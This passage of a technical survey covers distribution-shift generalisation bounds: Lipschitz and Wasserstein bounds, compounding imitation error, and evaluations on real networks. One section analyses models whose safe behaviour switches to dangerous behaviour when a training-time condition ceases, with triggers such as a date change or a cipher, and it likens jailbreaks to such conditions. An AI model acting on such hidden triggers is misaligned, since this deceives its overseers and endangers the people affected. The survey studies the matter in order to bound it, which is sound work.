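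Beyond that distance the classifier can fail completely. In an example by Kumar, Ma and Liang, the training inputs are (1, 1), labelled "yes", and (−1, −1), labelled "no". A classifier that uses only the second coordinate has zero ramp loss on them. Two shifts of 2/3 each move the inputs to (1, −1/3) and (−1, 1/3), and this classifier gets both wrong. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate stays right, but both classifiers fit the training data equally well.

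Unlabelled inputs from the halfway point can help, because the original classifier still classifies them correctly and its predictions can serve as labels for training a new one. Kumar, Ma and Liang tried this with a model that predicts gender from portraits of high-school students. After training on photos from 1905 to 1935, the model was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but only 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Retraining it directly on its own predictions for the latest photos raised the 75% to 77%, while retraining it gradually through the intervening years raised it to 84%.

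Their bound on the loss for this method can grow by a factor of 2/(1 − L_f · ρ) at every step, and so exponentially with the number of steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) extends the analysis to W1 and other Wasserstein distances, and its bound adds the distances between successive steps instead of multiplying the loss at each step.

### When the class proportions change

As with the smoothing guarantees for images, the label-preserving distance is infinite if the class proportions change, for example from 50% "yes" in training to 60% in deployment. We can get a finite bound by leaving the surplus 10% unmatched and counting it as wrong. If the distance for the other 90%, averaged over the whole distribution, is still 0.1, the bound rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

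We also need deployment labels to compute this distance, which is a harder problem. If all training readings are 4.99 and all deployment readings are 5.01, the inputs differ by only 0.02, but no training reading has the same label as a deployment reading. To use the ordinary W1 between inputs, we must assume something about how often labels change over short distances.

### Labels that rarely jump between close inputs

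If a labelling rule with values 0 and 1 has a finite Lipschitz constant L, differently labelled inputs are at least 1/L apart, so an empty gap must separate the classes. Probabilistic Lipschitzness, which Urner (2013) develops in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, allows inputs in this gap but uses a function φ(r) to limit the probability that an input from P has differently labelled inputs within distance r. For readings spread evenly from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5, φ(r) is r/5. If inputs become rarer towards the boundary, φ falls faster as r shrinks.

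Urner argues that common methods, such as copying the label of the nearest training example, already rely on close inputs usually having the same label. This kind of assumption is still used, for example in Pour and Ben-David's (2025) work on learning with very large sets of candidate models.

A limit on close pairs within P does not cover a shift, because Q may consist entirely of inputs just across the boundary. Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, therefore apply the condition to pairs (x′, x) from a transport plan between P and Q. For every slope s, they require

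Probability[ |y(x′) − y(x)| > s · |x′ − x| ] ≤ φ(s).

With labels 0 and 1, the condition fails only for pairs that have different labels and are less than 1/s apart.

This leads to a simple extension of the margin bound. If the labels in a pair agree, the ramp loss changes by at most L_f/γ times the distance. If they differ and the inputs are at least 1/s apart, it changes by at most 1, which is no more than s times the distance. The remaining pairs make up at most φ(s) of the total, and each adds at most 1. So, with the ordinary W1 between inputs and φ measured on its best plan,

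error on Q ≤ (share of P with margin below γ) + max(L_f/γ, s) · W1 + φ(s).

Suppose every reading in the oven rises by 0.1 while the correct threshold stays at 5. The label changes for 1% of the pairs, so the class proportions change and the label-preserving distance is infinite. But with γ = 1 and s = 2, this bound is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.31. Allowing no exceptions would require s = 10 and raise the bound to 1.1.

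The theorem by Courty and colleagues has a similar trade-off. Leaving aside sampling error, it is

error on Q ≤ W + (error of h* on P + error of h* on Q) + k · M · φ(s).

Here h* is the function with the lowest combined error among those that satisfy the condition, k is the loss's Lipschitz constant, and M is the most that h* can vary. W is a transport distance between labelled training examples and deployment inputs labelled by f. Each matched pair contributes k · s times the distance between its inputs, plus the loss between its labels. A larger s makes exceptions rarer but gives distance more weight. Computing W requires no deployment labels, so Courty and colleagues train f to minimise it. The errors of h* on Q and the size of φ remain assumptions.

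### Edits and embeddings

Text has no coordinates in which to measure a slope. One solution is to use the Levenshtein distance, which counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Two different texts are at least one edit apart, so every function with values between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 per edit. Assuming a finite constant therefore excludes none of these functions, and a useful bound needs a constant far below 1.

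Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, showed how to calculate such constants for convolutional text classifiers. They extend edit distance to the sequences of vectors inside the network and multiply the layers' constants. The gap between the top two class scores, divided by the result and rounded down, is a number of edits that cannot change the prediction. On AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics, 38.8% of predictions were correct and certified against one edit, and 13.9% against two. A classifier that always names the same topic would be correct about 25% of the time under any number of edits.

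Such a certificate is useful against typing errors, which leave the right answer unchanged. But inserting "not" takes four edits, counting the space, and can reverse the right answer. The target's constant is therefore at least 1/4 per edit, and its contribution alone makes the basic bound vacuous once the shift changes texts by an average of four edits.

We can instead measure distance between embeddings, the vectors that a network computes to represent texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a sentence of about 300 characters. In one, additional funding "may be available" for certain grants, and in the other, it "may very well be available". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

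For vectors of length 1, a cosine of c corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 2c), so the harmless rewording is 0.28 away and the negation only 0.20. If a model judges whether funding may be available, the right answer reverses over a distance of 0.20, so the target's constant is at least 5. If every prompt in deployment undergoes a harmless rewording of this size, the target contributes at least 5 × 0.28 = 1.4 to the basic bound, which makes the bound vacuous even though no right answer has changed.

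Edit distance and embedding distance can give different results for other changes. Translating the sentence into French would take well over a hundred edits, so the translation would be much farther from the original than the negation is in edit distance. But SONAR, the multilingual encoder used in the example, is designed to place translations close together.

These distances are small partly because similarity scores mostly reflect topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that a standard definition of similarity gives the lowest score to texts on different topics and does not account for negation. Other encoders may separate negations better. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moved the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction, in the text encoder of an image-and-text model. A function of these embeddings could tell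 "dog" from "not dog" with a slope of about 3.

Under any metric, slope times distance must be at least as large as the change in the right answer. An ideal metric would place texts far apart only when their right answers differ, but designing one requires knowing the right answers for the texts seen in deployment.

### Behaviour that depends on a condition

The right answer may also stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example adapted from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. He defined "grue" roughly as green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations support both descriptions equally.

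In Ebtekar and colleagues' version, a condition E holds throughout training but not in deployment. They call behaviour "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is also saferous, so we cannot tell from the data which of the two the model has learned. They note that most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) can be seen as introducing such a condition.

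A smoothness bound can exclude some of these switches. Suppose a model controls the oven and must never disable its safety cut-out. The target probability of this action is zero for every prompt, so the target's constant is zero and only the model's constant L matters. If the model's probability of taking the action is zero on all training prompts, then it is at most L · D on a prompt at distance D from the training set. A complete switch, from probability 0 to 1, therefore requires L to be at least 1/D.

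| Distance when E ceases | Limit for L = 2 | Limit for L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The bound thus limits the danger if L is small and the step taken when E ceases is also small. If the step is large, the bound allows a complete switch. Whether a step is large depends on the metric. Changing the year in a prompt from 2026 to 2027 changes one character, while writing the same request in a cipher may change every character. In an embedding, the year change could be the larger of the two. A limit on L in one metric also does not carry over to another.

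For many actions, a small L would also prevent correct behaviour. Opening a valve may be the correct response to one sentence and a dangerous response to its negation. If the two sentences are 0.2 apart, a model that always acts correctly needs an L of at least 5. That L also allows the action to switch completely under any condition that moves the input by 0.2 or more. Even the smoothest large transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained had an upper bound of 10 on L, which allows a complete switch over a distance of 0.1 in their metric.

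The condition may also not appear in the input, for example if commands that went to a simulator in training now go to a real oven. A fixed model behaves the same way on the same input, but an answer that was harmless in the simulator may now be dangerous. The covariate shift assumption then fails, so the bound does not apply.

Ebtekar and colleagues base their theory of generalisation on a preference for short programs rather than smooth functions. This can favour "safe" over "saferous" when describing E takes extra code, but checking a date takes very little code.

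## Sequential decisions and new tasks: when errors add to the shift

So far the predictor's outputs have not affected the readings it receives, so we could treat Q as fixed and ask how far it is from P. That changes if the model controls the oven. Suppose it learned to set the heater by imitating a skilled operator, so all its training readings come from the operator's runs. In deployment, a slightly wrong setting leads to a reading the operator would not have reached. The model may be less accurate there, so its next setting can take the oven even further from the training data. Since Q now depends on the model's mistakes, a guarantee must bound the shift distance as well as the error.

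### How a small error grows

Let G(x) be the reading one minute after x if the operator sets the heater, and F(x) the reading if the model does. Start one run under each from the same reading. After t minutes the operator's run is at y_t and the model's run is at x_t, a distance d_t apart. By the triangle inequality,

d_(t+1) = |F(x_t) − G(y_t)| ≤ |F(x_t) − F(y_t)| + |F(y_t) − G(y_t)|.

If F has Lipschitz constant L, then |F(x_t) − F(y_t)| is at most L · d_t. The remaining term is the effect of the model's mistake at a reading from the operator's run, where we have training data. If ε is a limit on this effect, then

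d_(t+1) ≤ L · d_t + ε.

The runs start together, so d_0 = 0, d_1 ≤ ε and d_2 ≤ ε(1 + L). After T steps,

d_T ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply Tε if L = 1. The table gives the limit on d_T as a multiple of ε.

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | 138,000 |

After 50 steps, the distance can be about 1,160 times ε for L = 1.1, but only about 10 times ε for L = 0.9. If ε limits only the average mistake at each step, the same recursion holds for the average distance. Pairing the two runs gives a transport plan, so this average is at least the W1 between the readings at step t. We can therefore use it in place of W1 in the basic bound.

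Suppose this bound is informative up to a distance of 1, and ε = 0.001. With L = 1.1, the limit on d_T exceeds 1 after 49 steps. Dividing ε by ten delays this only to 73 steps. With L = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the distance never exceeds 0.01.

The stability condition is therefore L < 1, which keeps the distance below ε/(1 − L) for any number of steps. It concerns F, which describes the oven and the model together, so the model may not recover well from deviations even if the operator does. We could instead split the distance at G(x_t) and use the operator's constant, but we would need to know the model's mistake at x_t, a reading that may not occur in the training data.

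### Errors in a learned model of the environment

Errors also accumulate when a model only predicts. In model-based reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict the next state of an environment, and a planner looks ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the predicted distribution of the next state is within a W1 distance Δ of the true one for every state and action. For a fixed sequence of n actions, they prove that the final W1 error is at most

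Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)),

where K is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. They can use the smaller one because Δ limits the error at every state, including those that never occur in training.

The error after n steps can equal this bound, as it does when the true next state is Kx and the model predicts Kx + Δ. K can exceed 1 even in simple environments. Asadi and colleagues calculate K = 2 for a grid world with walls, where a wall can stop an agent in one cell while an agent in the neighboring cell moves. With K = 2, the bound after ten steps is 1,023 times Δ.

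Planners often multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. This allows K to be slightly above 1, because the later errors count for less. If the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance, the error in the predicted total is at most

γ · K_R · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

The theorem assumes K < 1/2, but its proof requires only γK < 1. For γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 20. With K_R = 1, the bound becomes vacuous at Δ = 0.15 if K = 0.9, and at Δ = 0.013 if K = 1.04. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a bound of the same form for policies that react to the state, where the policy's slope also multiplies the error.

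Asadi and colleagues tested the effect of smoothness on two standard control tasks, Cart Pole and Pendulum. They limited the size of the learned model's weights, trained a policy inside the model, and ran that policy in the actual task. An intermediate limit worked best in both tasks. This is consistent with the theory, since a tight limit can prevent the model from fitting the dynamics, which raises Δ, while a loose one allows a large K.

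### Imitating continuous actions

Errors compound much less when actions are discrete. A model that chooses among a few heater settings can copy the operator's choice exactly, and when it does, it stays on the operator's run. If its chance of a mistake is ε at each step of that run, its chance of leaving the run within T steps is at most Tε, which is 5% for ε = 0.001 and T = 50. Even if every step after the first mistake goes as badly as possible, the expected loss grows no faster than T², and this holds without any smoothness assumption.

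With a continuous dial, the model almost never matches the operator exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that n exact samples of a function with slope at most 1 can be enough to learn it to within about 1/n, but the chance of an exactly correct prediction is still zero.

Their stability condition is less strict than L < 1. They require the effect of any deviation to be at most C · ρ^t times its original size after t steps, with ρ below 1. Since C can be above 1, a deviation may grow for a while before it shrinks. If the system under the model's control meets this condition, the extra cost in deployment is at most

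C(2 + L_f)/(1 − ρ)

times the total error in the model's actions on the expert's runs. Here L_f is the model's constant, and the cost per step lies between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. For C = 2, ρ = 0.9 and L_f = 1, the factor is 60 for any number of steps.

But we can't verify this condition without knowing how the system responds to the model's actions. Let x be an oven's deviation from its target temperature. If nobody touches the dial, x shrinks to 0.5x each minute, and turning the dial by u adds u. The operator chooses u = −0.8x, which leaves −0.3x. A second oven has its dial wired backwards, so turning it by u subtracts u. Its operator chooses u = 0.8x, which also leaves −0.3x. Both ovens are stable with or without their operators. But applying the first operator's rule, u = −0.8x, to the second oven gives 1.3x, so deviations grow by 30% a minute.

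Simchowitz and colleagues build a lower bound from a pair of two-dimensional systems with this property. The demonstrations don't reveal which system is the true one. Doing nothing would be stable on both, but it would be a poor imitation of the expert. The theorem covers every learning method that produces a smooth function of the current state, with or without random noise that does not depend on the state. For each such method, there is a problem on which the extra cost is at least a constant times

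min(1.05^T · ε_n, 1/(M · L_f²)).

Here M limits the policy's curvature, and ε_n is, up to a constant, an error a learner can achieve on the expert's own runs with n demonstrations. All the systems and experts in the theorem are smooth and stable. The factor 1.05^T is about 11 after 50 steps and 132 after 100. Because this is a lower bound, a better proof cannot remove the growth. The bound also covers offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards without interacting with the system.

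Other kinds of policy can avoid this result. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system from their proof and found that ordinary imitation drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, drifted less. Drift fell further when the policy chose four or eight actions at a time and executed them without checking the state in between, because the system's own stability shrinks the deviation when the actions do not react to the state. Leaving the controls at zero produced larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

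They also prove that ordinary imitation works if the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path. Such data show how the expert corrects deviations, so the model can learn the slope of the expert's response as well as the actions. To see why this helps, suppose that on the operator's run the slope of G is at most L_G and the slopes of F and G differ by at most η. If M now limits the second derivative of F, Taylor's theorem gives

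d_(t+1) ≤ (L_G + η) · d_t + (M/2) · d_t² + ε.

For L_G = 0.9, η = 0.02, M = 1 and ε = 0.001, the distance never exceeds 0.014. Matching derivatives thus replaces a limit on the slope of F everywhere with a limit on the operator's run. However, if ε exceeds (1 − L_G − η)²/(2M), which is 0.0032 here, the squared term makes the bound grow without limit.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one input at a time and combines each input with an internal state from the previous step. A disturbance in one input can therefore affect all later states. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2026), in *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization*, study this effect in LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. They treat distribution shift as a disturbance w_t added to each input, and they fit a linear system to the states of the trained network. In the linear system,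 the disturbance changes the state by δ_t, where

δ_t = A · δ_(t−1) + B · w_t.

The system's H-infinity norm is its worst-case gain, the largest possible ratio of the size of the deviations to the size of the disturbances. Each size is the square root of the sum of squares over the sequence. For a single state with A = 0.9 and B = 1, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the same factor as in the recursion for L = 0.9. The gain limits the deviations only if the system is stable. Termehchi and colleagues assume that it is, arguing that a well-trained LSTM should be stable.

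Let α be the largest size of the disturbance in any sequence, and β the most that the correct answers change. If the output layer has slope S and reads m successive states, and the loss has slope L_ℓ, then the expected loss changes by at most

L_ℓ · (β + S · √m · gain · α).

In this bound, β replaces the product of the target's slope and the distance. Termehchi and colleagues point out that W1 is at most α. But the bound doesn't cover every shift with a small W1, since a few sequences may still change a lot. It also has no term for the difference between the LSTM and its linear approximation, so it isn't proven for the network itself.

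The bound was tested on an LSTM that forecast a building's electricity use over the next 24 hours from the previous 96. Forecast error rose by about 0.05 kW when the largest disturbance was 0.08 kW, and by about 2.7 kW when it was 2.55 kW. The bound stayed above the measured change in loss in every test.

In a comparison, the new bound was tighter than the Hellinger certificate by Weber and colleagues. The certificate stopped applying at a shift of about 0.35 kW, while the new bound remained finite at every shift size tested. But squared error has no maximum, so a finite bound is useful only if it is lower than the error of a trivial forecast, such as repeating the previous day's values. The comparison used only additive disturbances, which the new bound requires, whereas the Hellinger certificate covers any shift within its range.

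Termehchi and colleagues also used the linear system to make the LSTM more robust without retraining it. They added a correction to each input, calculated from the network's state to lower the gain. For shifts that left the correct answers unchanged, this reduced the mean squared error by 75% on average for disturbances of fixed size and by 59% for those of random size.

### Distance between tasks

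An agent may also face a task that was not in its training data. We can then measure distance between whole tasks instead of inputs. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for teams of agents that learn only from recorded data. The regret on a task is the gap in expected total reward between the best policy for that task and the trained policy. If r is the distance from a new task to the nearest training task, they prove that

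regret on the new task ≤ ε_train + 2L · r.

The theorem assumes that all tasks share the same states and actions, and that the regret is at most ε_train on every training task. It also assumes that for every policy, the expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks.

The proof starts with the best policy for the new task. Using that policy on the nearest training task lowers its reward by at most L · r. On that training task, the trained policy is at most ε_train worse. Moving the trained policy to the new task lowers its reward by at most another L · r. Comparing with only the nearest training task is enough because ε_train bounds the regret on every training task, not just the average.

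Here L describes the tasks, so the network's own Lipschitz constant doesn't matter. A larger model can improve the bound only by lowering ε_train, while training on more tasks can reduce r.

Under the distance that Hidaoui and colleagues suggest, the bound is useful only if the tasks are very similar. For each state and action, they add the difference in reward to γR/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the next-state distributions, where R is the largest reward per step. The distance between the tasks is the largest of these sums, and their proof then gives L = 1/(1 − γ). Since the regret is never more than R/(1 − γ), the bound is vacuous once r reaches R/2. For γ = 0.99, this happens if the next-state probabilities differ by about 0.5% after a single action in a single state. Adding one wall to a grid world can make them differ by 100%, because the wall can block a move that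 always succeeded before.

Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption may fail when tasks differ abruptly. In their experiments, they replaced the distance with differences in simple features, such as the number of agents and shelves in a warehouse. Across four simulated environments, training on several tasks instead of one improved performance on unseen tasks by a factor of 3.2 on average. In the warehouse, more recordings of the same tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly on new ones, while larger models did better on both. The bound can't explain this difference between more recordings and larger models, because both affect it through ε_train.

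### Why safe behaviour may transfer less well

A model can also learn to turn a task description into a controller. The target's slope then measures how fast the right controller changes with the task. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this slope is often higher when the controller must be safe. For example, if a drone flies to a destination in open air, moving the destination slightly changes the best route only slightly. If a forbidden zone lies in the way, the same move can switch the best route from one side of the zone to the other.

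Their theorem is about a linear system with state x, action u and disturbance w:

x_(t+1) = A · x_t + B · u_t + D · w_t.

A matrix Q specifies the task by setting the penalties for deviations of the state from zero, while a fixed matrix R sets the cost of actions. The ordinary controller maximises the expected reward under random disturbances. The safe controller maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of limited total size. Both are functions of Q, and Slutzky and colleagues prove that

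Lip(safe) ≥ Lip(ordinary) · a³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)).

Lip is the Lipschitz constant of the map from Q to the controller, and the double bars denote the spectral norm. The number a is at most 1 and measures how closely the directions of A's largest effect, B's largest effect and R's smallest cost align.

The proof needs three assumptions:

- The norm of A is below a limit that depends on B and R, so deviations die out quickly without any control.
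- A, B and D are symmetric and commute with one another and with R, which allows the proof to use separate one-dimensional problems.
- In at least one of the directions that determine a, neither A nor D is zero.

In one dimension with B = R = 1, a = 1 and ‖A‖ must be below 0.26. The safe map is then at least 1/(6‖A‖) times as steep as the ordinary one, or about 1.7 times when ‖A‖ = 0.1. When ‖A‖ is above 0.17, this factor is less than 1, so the theorem doesn't show that the safe map is steeper. In numerical estimates with four-dimensional systems, the safe map was consistently steeper, even when the assumptions failed.

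Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate safe and ordinary teachers. They measured how much each agent's outputs differed from its teacher's, using a different scale in each setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error, training tasks | Error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Linear system | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
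| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| Customer records | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

In the customer-records setting, a language model with about a billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2. These errors measure how far the model's behaviour was from GPT-5.2's, not how harmful it was. The researchers also use the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for the difficulty of learning, so the theorem doesn't prove that safe behaviour must transfer badly. In the basic bound, a larger Lipschitz constant directly reduces the distance over which the bound is informative.

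### Training during deployment

One can also keep adding the new inputs to the model's training data, instead of bounding the shift for a fixed model. In imitation learning, the DAgger algorithm does this by having the expert provide the right action in states the model itself has reached. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, propose to keep training an AI research agent throughout deployment so that its error rate stays low as its inputs change. They say this argument fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can cause great harm before the next update.

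## What the bounds say on real models and real shifts

Most of the numbers so far come from small examples, because researchers have rarely calculated a whole bound for a real network. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) surveys 25 bounds for learners that have labelled data from P but only unlabelled inputs from Q. Nobody had calculated any of these bounds in full when proposing it, though a few researchers had calculated single terms, generally for models simpler than neural networks.

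In 22 of the 25 bounds, at least one term requires labels from Q. Usually this is some form of the joint error λ, which also appears in the Wasserstein bounds by Shen and colleagues and by Courty and colleagues. One can assume that λ is small, but covariate shift doesn't imply it, even if the supports overlap. Many of the bounds also contain a maximum over all classifiers in a class. Nobody can compute this maximum for neural networks, and searching for it gives only a lower bound on it, while the guarantee needs an upper bound.

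### Four bounds on digits and X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson found three bounds that they could hope to estimate, and adapted two of them to neural networks. They added a fourth that needs labels from Q, which they supplied for the sake of comparison. All four use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution around the trained weights. The theory compares this distribution with a "prior", a distribution over weights that must not depend on the data used to evaluate the bound. In one simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

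average error on P ≤ 2 · (average training error) + 2(KL + ln(1/δ))/n.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior. If the prior and posterior are both Gaussian with standard deviation s, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s².

Suppose s is 0.03, there are 50,000 examples, and training moves the weights by a total distance of 3. KL is then 5,000, and the last term is 0.20 for δ = 5%. One can cover a shift by weighting each training loss by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), but this multiplies the last term by the largest ratio, R. With R = 11, the last term rises to 2.2, so the bound is vacuous even if the network makes no mistakes.

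R was about 11 in both tasks. In the first, a network had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, on backgrounds that were either plain or taken from photographs. In training, 1/12 of the zeros had photographic backgrounds, 2/12 of the ones, and so on up to 10/12 of the nines. The remaining images formed the deployment set, so zeros on photographic backgrounds were 11 times as common there as in training.

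In the second task, a network had to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. The deployment images all came from one collection, which supplied only 9% of the training images. Breitholtz and Johansson made both tasks easier than most real ones, because the supports overlapped, covariate shift held by construction, and the calculation used the exact density ratios. In a popular benchmark that trains on photographs of house numbers and tests on handwritten digits, the supports don't overlap.

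Even so, all four bounds were above 1 on both tasks. The main cause was the sampling term, particularly where R multiplied it.

The researchers then chose a better prior by training the network for one pass on part of the training data and centring the prior on the resulting weights. They continued training on all the data and evaluated the bound on the data not used to choose the prior. In the example above, if the weights move only 0.3 from the prior, KL falls from 5,000 to 50 and the last term from 2.2 to 0.023. In the experiments, the new prior brought some of the bounds below 1.

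| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | compares how often random classifiers disagree on P and on Q | one term needs labels from Q |
| Importance weighting | weights each loss by its density ratio | R multiplies the sampling term |
| Multiplicative | multiplies an error term by R | R multiplies both error and sampling terms |
| MMD | adds the kernel distance between inputs | the distance is large for every classifier |

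The additive bound was the tightest, but only because it used the labels. Importance weighting came close without them, and Breitholtz and Johansson recommend it when the supports overlap. The MMD bound is most like the basic bound, since it adds a distance to the error. Better priors reduced its sampling term but not the distance. Breitholtz and Johansson did not evaluate a Wasserstein bound, because every one in their survey contains a term that needs labels from Q.

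These results are now partly out of date. Most earlier non-vacuous bounds for deep networks required compressing and retraining the network, so they did not apply to the original model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives bounds for unmodified networks, computed from the training set alone. This removes much of the sampling problem, but only for new data from P.

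The shift terms have proved harder to estimate. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) attributes the difficulty to mismatched supports between the training and deployment distributions. If a deployment input never occurs in training, it has no training label to compare with its deployment label, so the change in labels at that input is undefined. The paper proposes shift terms that remain defined in this case and estimators that converge to them. Chen and Xia's estimated bounds for enzyme families solve the same problem, but they need labels from Q.

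The LSTM bound by Termehchi and colleagues is a rare computed bound that does not need overlap. It was tightest when the disturbance had a fixed size and looser when the size varied, because it depends on the largest disturbance.

### The argument from adversarial examples

A better proof might tighten the sampling terms, but it can only tighten a bound that uses distance alone so far, because such a bound must hold for the worst Q at each distance. For many image classifiers, the error on the worst Q is very high. Ordinary image classifiers often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. These changes can be too small for a person to notice, so the right answer stays the same.

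Suppose that every input the classifier gets right has an adversarial example within distance r. To build a harmful Q at Wasserstein distance ρ, take a share ρ/r of the inputs, all of them correctly classified, and replace each with its adversarial example. The average distance moved is at most ρ, and the error on Q is ε + ρ/r. Any valid bound at distance ρ must therefore be at least

ε + ρ/r,

until this reaches 1. The informative radius is at most (1 − ε) · r, whatever the method of proof.

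A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values, each usually stored as a whole number from 0 to 255. Changing every value by one step moves the photograph by √150,528/255, or 1.52, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. If changes of this size can make a classifier with ε = 0.05 misclassify any photograph, every valid bound must reach 0.5 by a distance of 0.68 and 1 by a distance of 1.44.

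This argument depends on the classifier, because a bound can be informative at larger distances if the classifier's adversarial examples are farther away. For example, one LipNeXt network had correct and certified answers for 22.4% of ImageNet's test images at distance 1. Ignoring sampling error, its accuracy is therefore at least 22.4% on any shift that keeps the labels and moves no image farther than 1. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

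If we know only that the average distance is ρ, the guarantee is weaker. At most a share ρ of the images can move farther than 1, so

error on Q ≤ 0.776 + ρ,

which becomes vacuous at ρ = 0.224.

One can also reply by measuring distance in a network's features instead of in pixels. A tiny change in pixels may produce a large change in features, so the harmful Q may be far from P in feature space. A bound could then be informative at small feature distances, but it would still have to cover every Q at the same feature distance, including any that someone chose to cause errors.

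### Large distances that cost nothing

Suppose a new camera raises every colour value by 5% of the full range, and no value reaches the maximum. Every photograph moves by 0.05 × √150,528, or 19.4. The average image moves by the same amount, so no transport plan can have a smaller average distance, and W1 is 19.4. This is almost 13 times the distance for the one-step change.

A classifier that first subtracts each photograph's average brightness gives the same answers after the shift, so its accuracy doesn't change. But an adversarial shift at a small fraction of this distance may make all its answers wrong.

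Real collections of images lie between these extremes. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, measured how much accuracy a range of ImageNet classifiers lost on other datasets. The classifiers lost an average of 23 percentage points on natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions, and 33 points on synthetic shifts such as blur and noise.

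On ImageNet-A the average loss was 87 points. Its images are unaltered photographs, but the shift is still adversarial, because its creators used an ImageNet classifier's predictions to select images that such models get wrong. This is close to the worst case for the Hellinger bound, in which the inputs that a classifier already gets wrong become much more common.

### Do distances predict lost accuracy?

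A distance that gives no useful guarantee might still predict how much accuracy a model will lose. To test this, Guillory and colleagues measured several distances between ImageNet and synthetically altered versions of it. For each distance, they fitted a straight line relating it to the loss of accuracy, then used the line to predict the loss on new shifts.

One of the distances was the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of a network's features. The researchers also tried the "difference of confidences", which compares a classifier's average confidence (the probability it reports for its answer) on the two sets of images and uses no distance between inputs. If average confidence is 80% on ImageNet and 65% on new images, the difference is 15 points. The table shows the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

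| Method | New synthetic shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Average confidence as predicted accuracy | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | more than 9.2 | more than 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

The Fréchet distance was as good as any method when both the old and new shifts were synthetic. On natural shifts it did worse than average confidence. The MMD also did slightly worse than average confidence, with an error of 10 points. Measures based on how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart were barely better than assuming no change. The relation between distance and accuracy that holds for blur and noise therefore does not hold for sketches and new photographs.

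It does not always hold for blur and noise either. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested one network on many corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 61.06% at a Fréchet distance of 223.36 and 46.99% at 224.04. Similarly, its accuracy was 66.53% at an MMD of 87.63 (on their scale) and 47.73% at 88.35.

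These results are consistent with a valid bound, which only has to lie above the error, but they show that such a bound must be loose. At a Fréchet distance of 224.04, the bound must be at least 53%. If it rises steadily with distance, it is almost as high at 223.36, where the true error is 39%, so it overstates that error by about 14 points.

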